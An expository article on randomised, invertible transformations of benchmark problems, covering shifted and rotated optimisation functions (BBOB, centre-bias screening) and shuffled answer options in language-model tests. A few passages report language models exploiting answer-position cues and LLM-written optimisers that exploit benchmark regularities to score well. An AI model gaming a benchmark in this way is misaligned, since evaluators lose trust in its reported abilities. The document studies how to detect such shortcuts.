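# Randomised, invertible transformations of test items: from optimisation benchmarks to language-model evaluation

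## How a fixed regularity in a test becomes a shortcut

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that researchers use to compare methods. Any such set has regularities that its designers never intended. A method can take a shortcut by using one of them to score well without much of the ability that the benchmark exists to measure. One remedy is to apply a random but exactly reversible change to every problem, which removes the regularity and keeps the problem the same. Designers of tests for optimisation algorithms have long done this by moving and rotating their test functions. Evaluators of language models now do something similar when they shuffle answer options, draw new numbers for a word problem or rename the functions in a piece of code. It is less clear that the remedy works as well for language models, since a question has no coordinates to shift.

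### Functions in a box

Optimisation is the search for the input that makes some quantity as small as possible, such as the wing shape with the least drag. In black-box optimisation, the algorithm (or solver) has no formula for the quantity and can only propose an input and receive a number back. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a widely used benchmarking platform, gives the solver a known set of allowed inputs but no prior knowledge of the function f. The allowed inputs usually form a box, meaning that each variable has a lower and an upper limit. *COCO* measures time by the number of calls to f, or evaluations, which is sensible because in practice each call may stand for an hour of simulation. *IOHprofiler* (Doerr, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measures performance either by counting the evaluations needed to reach a fixed target value or by recording the best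 value found within a fixed number of evaluations. A benchmark suite is a collection of such problems, typically between twenty and a hundred of them on COCO.

### Questions with an answer key

A language-model evaluation has a simpler structure. Each item has a prompt and an accepted answer, and the list of accepted answers is the key. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer agrees with the key. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 such benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review use exact matching at least in part. Exact matching is objective and easy to apply,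 but it ignores how the model reached the answer.

The best-known shortcut is memorisation. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmarks are also published. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or material close to them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: the benchmark's own files, blog posts and solution write-ups, question-and-answer sets for later rounds of training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. For Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare the situation to two students who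 both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answers, so that nobody could tell them apart from the score alone.

Transformations work better against some degrees of contamination than others. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, and training material from roughly the same distribution as the test. Changing an item can stop a model from relying on a memorised copy, but it helps much less if the model has practised on thousands of items from the same template (a question with variables in place of its names and numbers).

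Most optimisation algorithms have no training data of this sort, but their designers can see the benchmark and tend to keep whichever version scores best. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) studies an automated form of this, in which a language model writes optimisers and a program selects among them by score. Code that exploits a regularity in the benchmark is then more likely to be selected, even if nobody intends it.

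### Two solvers with no ability

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², on the box where both variables run from −5 to 5, has its minimum of 0 at (0, 0), the centre of the box. A one-line program that always proposes the centre finds this minimum on its first evaluation, and would do the same for any other function with its minimum there, however jagged. Similarly, if the correct option is A for every question in a hundred-question multiple-choice test, a program that always prints A scores 100% without reading the questions.

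Some benchmarks have put the optimum or the correct answer in a predictable place. Vermetten and Rook (2026), in *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions*, recall that many test functions used to have their optimum in the centre, which made algorithms that start there look better than they were. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026), a comparison for building design, reports that one algorithm would have been the first choice on centred functions but came last on shifted and rotated versions of them. In the Hugging Face dataset *portallib tasks*, sample rows of TruthfulQA, which tests language models on common misconceptions, store the correct option first. EvalScope shuffles the choices before a model gets them, according to its documentation page *TruthfulQA*.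 Milder skews arise by accident. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, reports that GPT-4o had a strong tendency to make the second option correct when it wrote questions for the benchmark.

Language models can also pick up such cues. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) gave models nonsense questions and found that the models relied to varying degrees on the position of an answer, its label, or the distribution of correct answers among the worked examples in the prompt.

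Whether a regularity is a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to represent. If the minima of real engineering problems were usually near the centre of the search range, it would be good practice for an algorithm to search there first. Hansen and colleagues want test functions without artificial regularities that an algorithm could exploit, intentionally or not, but they concede that nobody knows which regularities are common in real problems. In multiple-choice tests, a regularity in the position of the correct answer is clearly a shortcut, because the tests are not meant to measure a preference for the letter A.

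### Changing a problem so that one can change it back

de Nobel, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *IOHexperimenter*, write a transformed problem as

F = T_y ∘ f ∘ T_x

The small circle means "after", so the formula runs from right to left. T_x changes the input, f evaluates the changed input, and T_y changes the result. If T_x subtracts a point s from the input and T_y adds a constant c to the value, the toy function becomes F(x) = (x₁ − s₁)² + (x₂ − s₂)² + c, and its minimum moves to s. With s = (2, −1) and c = 0, the midpoint program gets a value of 5 instead of 0. An algorithm that actually searches ends up at (2, −1), and subtracting s from its answer recovers the old minimum.

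A transformation is bijective, or invertible, when it pairs old and new values one to one, so no information is lost and every answer has exactly one counterpart. It is parameterised when its exact form depends on numbers, here s and c. It is seeded when a random-number generator produces those numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone using the same seed gets the same numbers. Each draw of the numbers gives one instance, a concrete version of the problem. In a minimisation problem, the output transformation T_y must also preserve order, because multiplying every value by −1 is invertible but turns a minimum into a maximum.

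A transformation can meet all these conditions and still leave the shortcut intact. For strings of zeros and ones, Doerr and colleagues use the form a·f(σ(x ⊕ z)) + b, in which z marks the bits to flip, σ reorders the bits, and a and b stretch and shift the value. Suppose f counts the ones in a four-bit string and the aim is to get as many as possible. A program that always submits 1111 gets full marks. Reordering and flipping are both random and exactly reversible, but only flipping affects this shortcut. Reordering leaves 1111 unchanged. Flipping the first and third bits turns it into 0101, which scores 2 out of 4, and the best submission becomes 0101, because the flip turns that into 1111.

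Shuffling answer options fits the same formula. Suppose a question asks for the planet closest to the Sun, with the options A Mercury, B Venus, C Earth and D Mars. A permutation π moves the content of slot A to C, B to A, C to D and D to B, so the new item has the options A Venus, B Mars, C Mercury and D Earth. The answer key f maps an item to its correct letter. T_x restores the original order of the options, f returns A, and T_y applies π to that letter and returns C. If a model answers C on the new item, the inverse of π gives A, its answer in the original lettering. Four options have 24 orders, and each has an exact inverse. In optimisation, the answer is an input of f, so T_x maps it back to the original problem, whereas a model's letter is an output and needs the inverse of T_y.

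*DEVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such pairs of changes more generally as cases where, if two inputs differ in a certain way, their correct outputs must differ in a matching way. For example, swapping the start and end of a path through a tree reverses the correct path.

Shuffling answer options can break a question if some options refer to others. LegalBench.PT reports 18 questions with options such as "none of the above" or "both a) and b)". After a shuffle, the letters in such an option refer to the wrong answers, and options that were above it may now be below. LegalBench.PT therefore kept the original option order in questions with cross-references, and where the last option was an "all" or a "none", it shuffled only the options before it.

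Evaluators also have to decide how many instances to draw. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) shuffled the options of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, once and with a fixed seed. This spreads the correct answers across the positions but yields a single instance, which can leak into training data. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) used two seeds, because all 24 orders of nearly 14,000 questions would have produced more than 300,000 prompts. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used each test question four times, with the options rotated so that the correct one appears once in each position, so a program that always prints A scores exactly 25% rather than 25% on average.

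A solver is invariant to a transformation when its performance does not change under it. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on a well-known optimiser, treats invariance to shifts as a given. Invariance is useful because when a solver performs equally well on a whole class of functions, a result on one of them applies to the others. The definition requires the starting point to move with the function, so an algorithm that always starts in the middle of the box does not meet it.

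### What a drop in the score can mean

Scoring the same solver on the original items and on the transformed ones shows whether it relies on a shortcut. A random shuffle lowers the expected score of the program that prints A to 25%, which is chance. The midpoint program keeps some of its advantage, because the midpoint is no longer the answer but is still closer to it on average than a random point in the box. If each coordinate of s is uniform between −4 and 4, the function's expected value is about 10.7 at the midpoint and about 27.3 at a random point.

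A drop in score has two possible causes. Suppose one model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and picks A for the rest. On the test whose key is always A, it scores 100. After the options are shuffled, it still gets those 60 right, plus about 10 of the other 40 by luck, so it scores about 70. A second model solves 100 arithmetic problems by calculation, then gets 30 of them wrong when the numbers are larger. Its score also falls from 100 to 70, but it never used a shortcut. The second case is a realistic concern because, as Bean and colleagues point out, writers of calculator-free exams such as AIME, an American mathematics competition, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and randomly drawn replacements will not always do so.

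A difficulty control can tell the two causes apart. Random search is a good control in optimisation because it proposes points blindly and so cannot rely on a shortcut. If it also does worse after the transformation, good points have become harder to find. Vermetten and Rook ran random search alongside their algorithms. On one problem, its performance stayed steady under a form of rotation, while an algorithm named MOEA/D went from extremely good results to worse than random search. That drop is hard to explain by greater difficulty. The check is worth making even for standard transformations. *MA-BBOB* (2023) notes that the transformations in the most heavily used suite aim to preserve a function's high-level structure, yet some low-level features vary significantly between instances.

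Multiple-choice tests lack an equally convenient measure of difficulty, because random guessing scores 25% on average on four-option questions, however hard they are. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring side skills separately. If a task requires a strict output format or some background knowledge, evaluators should first test the model on that alone. The same applies to any skill that the transformation adds, such as decoding unfamiliar symbols.

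Changes that are not invertible make the comparison harder still. In the older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, wrong options can be paraphrases of one another, so choosing the odd one out beats chance whatever order the options are in. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* cuts each item down to one correct and one incorrect option. It reports that nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and takes this as a sign that the extra options had given no clear advantage. That inference is shaky, because a blind guess succeeds at most one time in five with four or five wrong options but half the time with only one, so scores could rise even as a shortcut disappeared. A permutation does not change the number of options, so the chance level stays the same.

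Some of the gap between two scores is also noise. To account for this, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses one seed for all models and a paired test on the questions that a model gets right in one order and wrong in the other. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to fix the family of transformations before scoring and to report both scores with intervals. Even then, they call a gap beyond chance "evidence, not proof" that a model has relied on familiar patterns.

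Three questions apply to any benchmark and its transformed version. The first is which cue the transformation varies. Shuffling the answer options changes the position of the correct one, so a solver that relied on position will do worse. The second is which cue stays fixed. Shuffling preserves the wording of the options, and *Does Question Really Matter?* reports that many language models do significantly better than random selection with the question left out. The third is how much harder the transformation makes the test for a solver that never used the shortcut and now has to do the same work in a less familiar form.

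## Search algorithms that find the optimum only when it is at the centre

Evolutionary computation is a family of optimisation methods modelled on biology. They keep a population of candidate points, mix or perturb them to make new points, and retain the better ones. These methods are almost impossible to analyse mathematically, so researchers judge new ones by their benchmark scores. In a collection of classic benchmark functions that Yao and others published in 1999, 40% of the problems have their optimum at or near zero.

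Jakub Kůdela came across the consequences of this centre bias while comparing algorithms. According to his employer, Brno University of Technology, he knew of two earlier cases in which a colleague had pointed out the fault in a single publication, and he concluded that the error was systemic. In *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*, Kůdela (2022) tested seven recent methods from respected journals, all with an operator that pulls points towards the centre. He compared them with differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation, two of the oldest methods in the field, on shifted problems and more advanced benchmarks. One of the seven was consistently better than the two older methods, three were on par, two did very badly, and the worst was barely better than random search. A method with a centre bias can therefore still search well, but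 nobody could have identified the one that did from results on centred functions.

Kůdela chose those seven because they had the fault, so they don't show how common it is. To find out, he screened 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022, using code from a popular Python library and the MathWorks repositories. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) reports a centre bias in 47 of them. The earliest of the 47 is Teaching Learning-based Optimization, from 2012. The Grey Wolf Optimizer followed in 2014 and has thousands of citations and many variants. Other researchers described its defect in 2019, but comparisons continued to include the optimizer. One group of three researchers contributed to 20 of the 47 methods, so the 47 are not independent inventions.

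Test functions with the optimum away from the centre were already available before the first method on the list was published. *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (LaTorre, Molina and colleagues, 2020) points out that several benchmarks since 2005 have moved the optimum in this way. Researchers proposing new methods could still test them on the old functions.

The error can be large for someone choosing an algorithm. Harris hawks optimization, one of the 47, went from first to last in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*. On the centred version of Rastrigin, a bumpy function, with 30 variables and 1,200 evaluations, its median result was 10.5, among the best of eleven solvers. On the shifted and rotated version it was 339, the worst. Rotation may account for some of that difference, but the method also finished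 in the bottom two on three route-planning problems and on all three objectives of a building-design problem. Its results on the shifted functions predicted this poor performance much better than its results on the centred ones.

### The shift-ratio test

The 2023 screening treats each algorithm as a black box and measures only its errors with the optimum in two different places. Kůdela uses 13 classic functions of 30 variables. Eight have their optimum exactly at zero, and four have it within one unit of zero in every coordinate. The remaining function, Schwefel's F08, has its optimum at about 420.9 in every coordinate, with each variable ranging from −500 to 500.

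The test runs the algorithm 20 times on each function, with at most 50,000 evaluations per run, and averages the error, which is the best value found minus the true minimum. It then replaces f(x) with f(x + s), where s is 10% of the search range in each coordinate, and runs the algorithm another 20 times. The shift ratio is the second average error divided by the first. For example, the sphere function, which adds up the squares of the coordinates, has a search range from −100 to 100 in each coordinate, so s is 20 and the optimum moves from 0 to −20.

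Any error below 10⁻⁸ counts as 10⁻⁸, because an algorithm that finds the exact optimum would otherwise cause a division by zero. The overall result is the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which is the thirteenth root of their product. A value above 10 is taken to confirm a centre bias. The ratios on four of the functions and the overall means for five of the methods are as follows.

| Method | Sphere | Schwefel 2.22 | F08 | Rastrigin | Geometric mean of all 13 |
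|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Bee Colony | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Differential Evolution | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LSHADE | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Satin Bowerbird Optimizer | 2.05 | 49,500 | 0.86 | 1.41 | 3.95 |
| Runge Kutta Optimizer | 130 | 205 million | 1.17 | 2.99 billion | 73,600 |

The Satin Bowerbird Optimizer's results illustrate why the mean is geometric. Its ratio on one function is enormous, which Kůdela suspects is a fluke. With that ratio included, an ordinary average would be about 3,800, but the function multiplies the geometric mean by only 2.3. A method with a ratio of a hundred million on two functions and 1 on the other eleven would still fail, with a geometric mean of 17.

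F08 works as a sanity check. Its optimum is far from the centre both before and after the shift, so a pull towards the centre does not help. All five methods, including the Runge Kutta Optimizer, have a ratio close to 1 on it.

The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but a threshold of 100 would still flag 41 of the 47 methods, and 37 have a mean ratio above 1,000. Methods near the threshold include the Bird Swarm Algorithm, which was flagged at 10.9, and Moth Search, which passed at 8.4.

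In all 13 functions, every coordinate of the optimum also has the same value, and the shift preserves this because it adds the same amount to each coordinate. A program that tried only points with equal coordinates would be searching along one line instead of in 30 dimensions. It would do very well on both the shifted and unshifted versions and get a ratio near 1. Later suites remove this shortcut too, by drawing a separate random shift for each coordinate.

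### Why the points drift to zero

The simplest rule with this fault halves the current point at every step:

x ← 0.5x

On f(x) = x², starting from x = 4, the rule gives 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. After 20 steps x is 4/2²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the error is around 10⁻¹¹. The rule gets this close without using any value of f. If the optimum moves to 1, so that f(x) = (x − 1)², the rule still converges to 0, where the error is 1. It does land on 1 at its second step, and a benchmark that keeps the best point visited would count that as a success, but this happens only because the starting point is 4. With the optimum at −1, every point on the path has an error above 1. An error of 1 on the shifted function and the floor of 10⁻⁸ on the original would give a shift ratio of a hundred million.

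The contraction is harder to spot in a real algorithm. Suppose each step divides every coordinate by a fresh random number between 1 and 2. The path looks irregular, but twenty steps shrink a typical coordinate by a factor of about 2,000. The Grey Wolf Optimizer also multiplies coordinates by random factors, and Xu and colleagues describe this kind of contraction as typical of biased methods designed by people.

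There is an exact condition for avoiding the problem. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Design of Translation, Scale, and Rotation Invariant Variation Operators for Metaheuristics*, consider an operator h that takes some current points and returns a new one. It is translation invariant if moving all the current points by b moves the new point by b too:

h(x₁ + b, x₂ + b, …) = h(x₁, x₂, …) + b

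If h is linear, the new point is r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … with fixed weights. Adding b to every point adds (r₁ + r₂ + …)b to the result, which equals b only if the weights sum to one. The halving rule fails this condition because its single weight is 0.5. If the current point moves from 4 to 14, the new point should move from 2 to 12, but the rule puts it at 7.

Differential evolution makes new points with x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃), where F is a constant. The weights are 1, F and −F, which sum to one. A rule can also contract the population without favouring the centre. The weights in 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ also sum to one, and this rule pulls a point halfway towards another member of the population, wherever the population is.

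Tian and colleagues also tested what happens when an operator breaks the condition. They changed a standard crossover, which blends the coordinates of two parent points, so that its weights summed to 0.1. They ran both versions on functions of 30 variables, first with the optimum at zero and then with it at −6 in every coordinate. On Schwefel 2.22, the standard crossover reached an average value of 5.4 before the move and 5.2 after it, while the altered one went from 10⁻⁴⁹, effectively zero, to 10¹². On a second Schwefel function, the altered crossover lost its advantage after the move but ended roughly level with the standard one, at 5.0 against 4.9. How much the move worsens a biased operator's results therefore depends a good deal on the function.

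The condition covers only the operators, so an algorithm can satisfy it and still begin every run at the same fixed point.

### Origin bias and centre bias

The halving rule pulls points towards the origin, where all coordinates are zero, rather than towards the centre of the box. In a box from −5 to 5, the two points coincide. All of Kůdela's boxes are symmetric about zero, so his test cannot distinguish a pull towards the origin from a pull towards the centre, and he uses "centre-bias" and "zero-bias" as synonyms.

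Xu and colleagues distinguish origin-biased from centre-biased algorithms by leaving the optimum at zero and changing the limits from −B and B to −B/2 and 3B/2. With B = 5, the box runs from −2.5 to 7.5 and its centre is at 2.5. The halving rule still goes to zero and finds the optimum, so it is origin-biased. A program that proposes the midpoint now submits 2.5 and misses the optimum, so it is centre-biased. The check works only for algorithms that respect the limits they are given. A re-screening of 330 human-designed methods flagged nearly half, and most of those were origin-biased.

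Origin bias is harder to defend than bias towards the centre of the search box, because the position of zero is often just a convention. For example, a temperature variable has a different zero in degrees Celsius and in kelvins, so an origin-biased algorithm would search differently depending on the unit. By contrast, somebody chose the limits of the box for the problem at hand, so they may carry some information about where good solutions are.

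### Searching a function with nothing to find

Both biases are special cases of structural bias, in which an algorithm visits some regions more than others for reasons unrelated to the function. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) described this problem eight years before Kůdela's article and introduced a way to detect it. The test function, f₀, ignores its input and returns a new random number between 0 and 1 at every call, so no place in the box is better than any other. If an algorithm runs many times on f₀, its best points should therefore be spread evenly over the box, and any pattern in them must come from the algorithm. The halving rule would fail this test because most of the points it visits are close to zero, so the best one usually will be too.

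Testing whether points are spread evenly is hard. Vermetten, van Stein and colleagues (2021) note in *BIAS* that earlier statistical tests missed milder patterns that were clearly visible in a plot. Their toolbox combines 39 tests and then uses a trained classifier to predict the type of bias. The points may gather in the centre, at the bounds or in clusters, leave gaps, or fall on a regular grid. They applied the toolbox to 432 existing algorithms, and most of the bias they found was towards the centre or a grid.

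The BIAS toolbox and the shift ratio can disagree. Particle swarm optimisation has a shift ratio of 0.97 in Kůdela's screening, which indicates almost no dependence on a central optimum, yet Xu and colleagues report that BIAS flags it. A common reason for a flag is clipping. When a step would leave the box, many algorithms put the point exactly on the boundary, so points pile up there. This structural bias gives an algorithm no special advantage on functions with a central optimum. The shift ratio is the more direct check for a shortcut because it measures whether moving the optimum changes the algorithm's error, while BIAS describes how the algorithm behaves.

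### When the middle is a good place to look

Guessing the centre can be a good strategy when the optimum could be anywhere and the solver has to choose its guesses in advance. *Variance Reduction for Better Sampling in Continuous Domains* (Meunier, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where each coordinate of the optimum comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve around zero. In high dimensions, drawing the guesses from the same distribution works poorly. As with the midpoint program on shifted functions, the centre is closer to the optimum on average than a random guess is, with a squared distance of 1 per dimension against 2. In 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random guesses is still at 1.29 per dimension, so a single guess at the centre is better than all of them. In 20 dimensions, the best of 1,000 is at 0.66, which is closer than the centre.

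Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search*, had already proved more generally that guessing the centre beats random guessing unless the number of guesses grows exponentially with the dimension. Meunier and colleagues show that drawing the guesses from a narrower bell curve does better still, lowering the figure for 100 dimensions to 0.90. The optimum is random in all these results, so none of the gain comes from a badly designed benchmark.

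The same effect appears in complete algorithms. Xu and colleagues examined a version of CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples points from a bell-shaped cloud and reshapes the cloud based on the results. This version always started at the centre and had a shift ratio of 22, so the test flagged it. But on functions with randomly placed optima, it scored 0.50 on a scale where 1 is best, and only 0.23 when it started at a random point instead. The algorithm that won on the shifted and rotated functions in the architectural comparison also starts at the centre of the box. Xu and colleagues conclude that a piece of code should be checked for whether it still helps when the optimum moves. Starting CMA-ES at the centre does still help, whereas the halving rule does not.

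An optimum at the centre may also be easier to find, which complicates the interpretation of a shift ratio. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) placed the optimum of blended test functions at the centre, at the bounds and elsewhere. For one of the blends, all groups of CMA-ES variants did best with the optimum at the centre, whatever their structural bias. Even variants biased towards the bounds could struggle when the optimum was at the bounds. A modest ratio could therefore arise just because the shifted problem is harder. This could not plausibly explain ratios in the thousands, because Kůdela's shift is small. On the sphere function, it raises the average value at a random point by only 12%.

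The case for guessing near the centre also depends on knowing roughly where optima tend to be. Cauwet and colleagues recommend moving guesses towards the centre when the distribution of the optimum is known. When it was unknown, they got better results in a wide range of experiments with a different adjustment. For variables with fixed limits, this adjustment moves guesses closer to the boundaries.

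## The BBOB suite: random shifts, rotations and warps of 24 functions

The shift-ratio test detects centre bias after an algorithm has been published. A benchmark can also avoid rewarding the bias in the first place, as BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking) does. This suite of 24 functions, which researchers run through the COCO platform, appeared in 2009, three years before the earliest method on Kůdela's list. *Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2009* (Finck, Hansen and colleagues, 2009) gives a formula for each function and, for most of them, explains what it is meant to test, such as whether a solver gets stuck on plateaus. Researchers have tested hundreds of algorithms on the suite, according to *MA-BBOB*.

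No solver runs on the 24 base functions themselves. Brockhoff, Tušar and colleagues (2016), in *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites*, write the function that a solver gets as

f(x) = H(f_raw(T(x)))

This is the formula F = T_y ∘ f ∘ T_x again, except that T and H can each be a chain of several transformations. The seed is an integer called the instance number. Developers are usually advised to run 10 to 15 instances per function, and the default instances may change from year to year so that developers do not overfit to them. Hansen and colleagues use the transformations to prevent a solver from succeeding just by exploiting a property such as a fixed optimum, and to create many versions of each problem, ideally of similar difficulty.

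### One function in two dimensions

Function 10, or f10, is an ellipsoid. With two variables, its base form is

f_raw(z) = z₁² + 1,000,000 z₂²

The function has its minimum value, 0, at the origin. Its contour lines are ellipses a thousand times as long as they are wide, so it looks like a narrow, straight valley. BBOB applies a shift, a rotation, a warp and an offset to turn it into an instance.

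For most functions, BBOB draws each coordinate of the optimum uniformly between −4 and 4, in a box that runs from −5 to 5. If the draw is (2, −1), then z₁ = x₁ − 2 and z₂ = x₂ + 1, and the value at the midpoint of the box rises from 0 to 1,000,004. These ranges keep the optimum at least 1 away from every edge, so all points within a distance of 1 of it are still inside the box, and random search is as likely to land that close as it was before the shift.

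The shifted function is still separable, so a solver can use a second shortcut and optimise one variable at a time. The best x₁ is 2 whatever the value of x₂, and the best x₂ is likewise always −1. Two one-dimensional searches therefore solve the problem exactly, and twenty would solve the twenty-variable version.

Rotation takes this away. BBOB fills a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and adjusts its columns until they are perpendicular and of length one. One such matrix gives

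z₁ = 0.8(x₁ − 2) + 0.6(x₂ + 1)
z₂ = −0.6(x₁ − 2) + 0.8(x₂ + 1)

The valley now runs diagonally across the box. Starting from the midpoint, a search along x₁ alone reaches the valley floor at about (3.33, 0), reducing the value from 4,000,001 to 2.78. After that, changing either variable alone leads up the valley wall, so each search can take only a tiny step. Halving the distance to the optimum takes about 160,000 rounds of searching along x₁ and then x₂. Getting within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum value, BBOB's usual target, takes about 2.2 million rounds.

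The rotation does not change the shape of the valley. A solver that adapts to the valley's direction, as CMA-ES does by reshaping its cloud of points, can follow it whichever way it runs, so rotation adds no difficulty beyond a different starting position. Rotation can make the problem much harder for a solver that searches one coordinate at a time. Whether that counts as removing a shortcut depends on how many real problems are separable. Finck and colleagues regard non-separable problems as much more difficult and designed most of the suite to be non-separable. They also kept a separable ellipsoid, f2, so that the difference between a solver's results on f2 and on the rotated version, f10, indicates how much it relies on separability. The bumpy Rastrigin function likewise appears both without and with rotation, as f3 and f15.

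After the rotation, the ellipsoid is still an exact quadratic. A quadratic in two variables has six coefficients, so a solver that assumes this form can calculate them from six well-chosen evaluations and jump to the minimum on the seventh. The oscillating warp, T_osz, spoils the calculation. For positive z it is

T_osz(z) = exp(ln z + 0.049[sin(10 ln z) + sin(7.9 ln z)])

For negative z, the warp has the same form with slower waves and a minus sign, and it maps zero to zero. It changes a coordinate by about 10% at most and never changes the order of two values, so it is invertible. At the midpoint of the box, z is (−1, 2) after the rotation and (−1, 1.988) after the warp, which lowers the function value from 4.00 million to 3.95 million. The valley keeps its overall shape, but small ripples make the fitted quadratic slightly wrong everywhere.

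The last step adds a random constant to the function's value. About half of the constants lie between −100 and 100, and all lie within ±1,000. Because the minimum is no longer always zero, a solver can't rely on stopping when it reaches zero or shortening its steps as the value approaches zero. The constant makes no difference to the many algorithms that only compare values with one another.

Some functions get a different warp, T_asy, which breaks symmetry. It leaves negative coordinates unchanged and raises positive ones to a power that grows with the coordinate. In the two-dimensional Rastrigin function, it turns a second coordinate of 4 into 6.96, while −4 stays the same. Many solvers draw new points from a symmetric bell curve, and Finck and colleagues did not want symmetric functions to favour those solvers.

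Few functions get every transformation. The sphere gets only a shift and an added constant, because rotating it does not change it. The quadratic calculation therefore still solves every instance, so solvers designed around quadratic models keep their advantage on this one function out of 24. The designers kept the sphere anyway because it shows how fast an algorithm can converge on an easy problem.

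### Functions with an optimum in a special place

Not every function in the suite has its optimum drawn uniformly between −4 and 4. In *BBOB Instance Analysis* (2022), Long, Vermetten and colleagues plotted the optimum for 500 instances of each function and found seven exceptions: f4, f5, f8, f9, f19, f20 and f24.

Three of the seven functions randomise only the signs of the optimum's coordinates. Each coordinate is 5 or −5 in f5, about 2.10 or −2.10 in f20, and 1.25 or −1.25 in f24. In two dimensions each function has four possible optima, so a program with the formulas built in could try all of them, across the three functions, in twelve evaluations. With twenty variables each function has about a million sign combinations, so this approach is much less useful. In f8 each coordinate of the optimum lies between −3 and 3, and f4 treats odd and even coordinates differently.

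The remaining two, f9 and f19, are rotated but not randomly shifted. Their formulas put the optimum at a fixed distance from the centre, which is √D/2 when the number of variables, D, is at most 64. The rotation changes only its direction. With twenty variables that distance is 2.2, while the optimum of an ordinary BBOB function is typically about 10 from the centre. Searching near the centre therefore still helps on these functions, and one of the optimisers a language model wrote for Xu and colleagues exploited this. In the large-scale version of the suite, Hansen and colleagues give f9 a random optimum between −3 and 3.

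Some of these exceptions are hard to avoid. The formula for f20, a Schwefel function, has lower minima outside the search box, so BBOB adds a penalty there to keep solvers away from them. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* left its own Schwefel function out of the shifted and rotated set for a similar reason. Rotation would have moved some points from inside the box to outside the function's original domain, where some values are lower than the official minimum.

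### Flipping bits instead of shifting points

For strings of zeros and ones, the counterpart of a shift is flipping a random set of bits, an operation called XOR. Yin, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of spatial transformations on landscape features of CEC2022 basic benchmark problems*, give the example of OneMax, where the goal is to get as many ones as possible. After the flip, the score is the number of bits that match a hidden string, which is equally likely to be any string. A program that always submits all ones therefore gets half the bits right on average, as does any other fixed submission.

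OneMax is still easy to solve one bit at a time after XOR. A solver can evaluate any string, then flip each bit in turn and keep the flips that raise the score, which takes at most n + 1 evaluations for n bits. Like a shift, XOR prevents a solver from relying on a known position of the optimum but keeps the function separable.

Unlike BBOB's shift, flipping bits maps the set of all strings onto itself, so no string is better than another when averaged over random flips. The shift moves part of the original function out of the search box and brings in a new part from the other side.

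### What 500 instances per function showed

Long and colleagues tested how similar BBOB's instances are. They sampled each of the 500 instances at 1,000 points, repeated this 100 times, and calculated 65 landscape features, which are numerical summaries of a function's shape, such as how skewed its values are or how well a straight line fits them. With five variables, many features differed significantly between instances of the same function. The differences were smaller with twenty variables, and a few functions, including f5 and f24, had no significant differences in either case.

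Even the sphere had many, although its instances differ only by a shift and a constant. A one-variable version shows why. On the interval from −5 to 5, a straight line explains none of the variation in x², but it explains 91% of the variation in (x − 4)². The parabola is the same, but the interval now contains mostly one of its arms. Without a box there would be no difference. BBOB's formulas are valid everywhere, and its designers did not intend the box as a hard limit, but many researchers use it as one.

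Instances with different features can be equally hard, so Long and colleagues also ran eight algorithms 50 times each on every five-variable instance. Random search performed about equally well on all instances of a function, so by this measure the transformations had not made good points noticeably rarer. The performance of another algorithm, SPSA, varied between instances even on the sphere function, which fits earlier evidence that SPSA has a structural bias.

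Results for differential evolution and DiagonalCMA, a variant of CMA-ES, also varied on some functions, including f12, a rotated ridge. Long and colleagues had expected both algorithms to be invariant, and they suggest that the limits of the box and the choice of starting points explain the variation. A simpler possible explanation for DiagonalCMA is that it adapts its step sizes only along the coordinate axes, so a rotation can affect it even without a box.

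The 500 instances also showed where good values tend to be. Averaged over instances, the suite has a clear skew towards the centre. For the sphere, if s is the random optimum, the expected value at a point x is

E‖x − s‖² = ‖x − E[s]‖² + a constant

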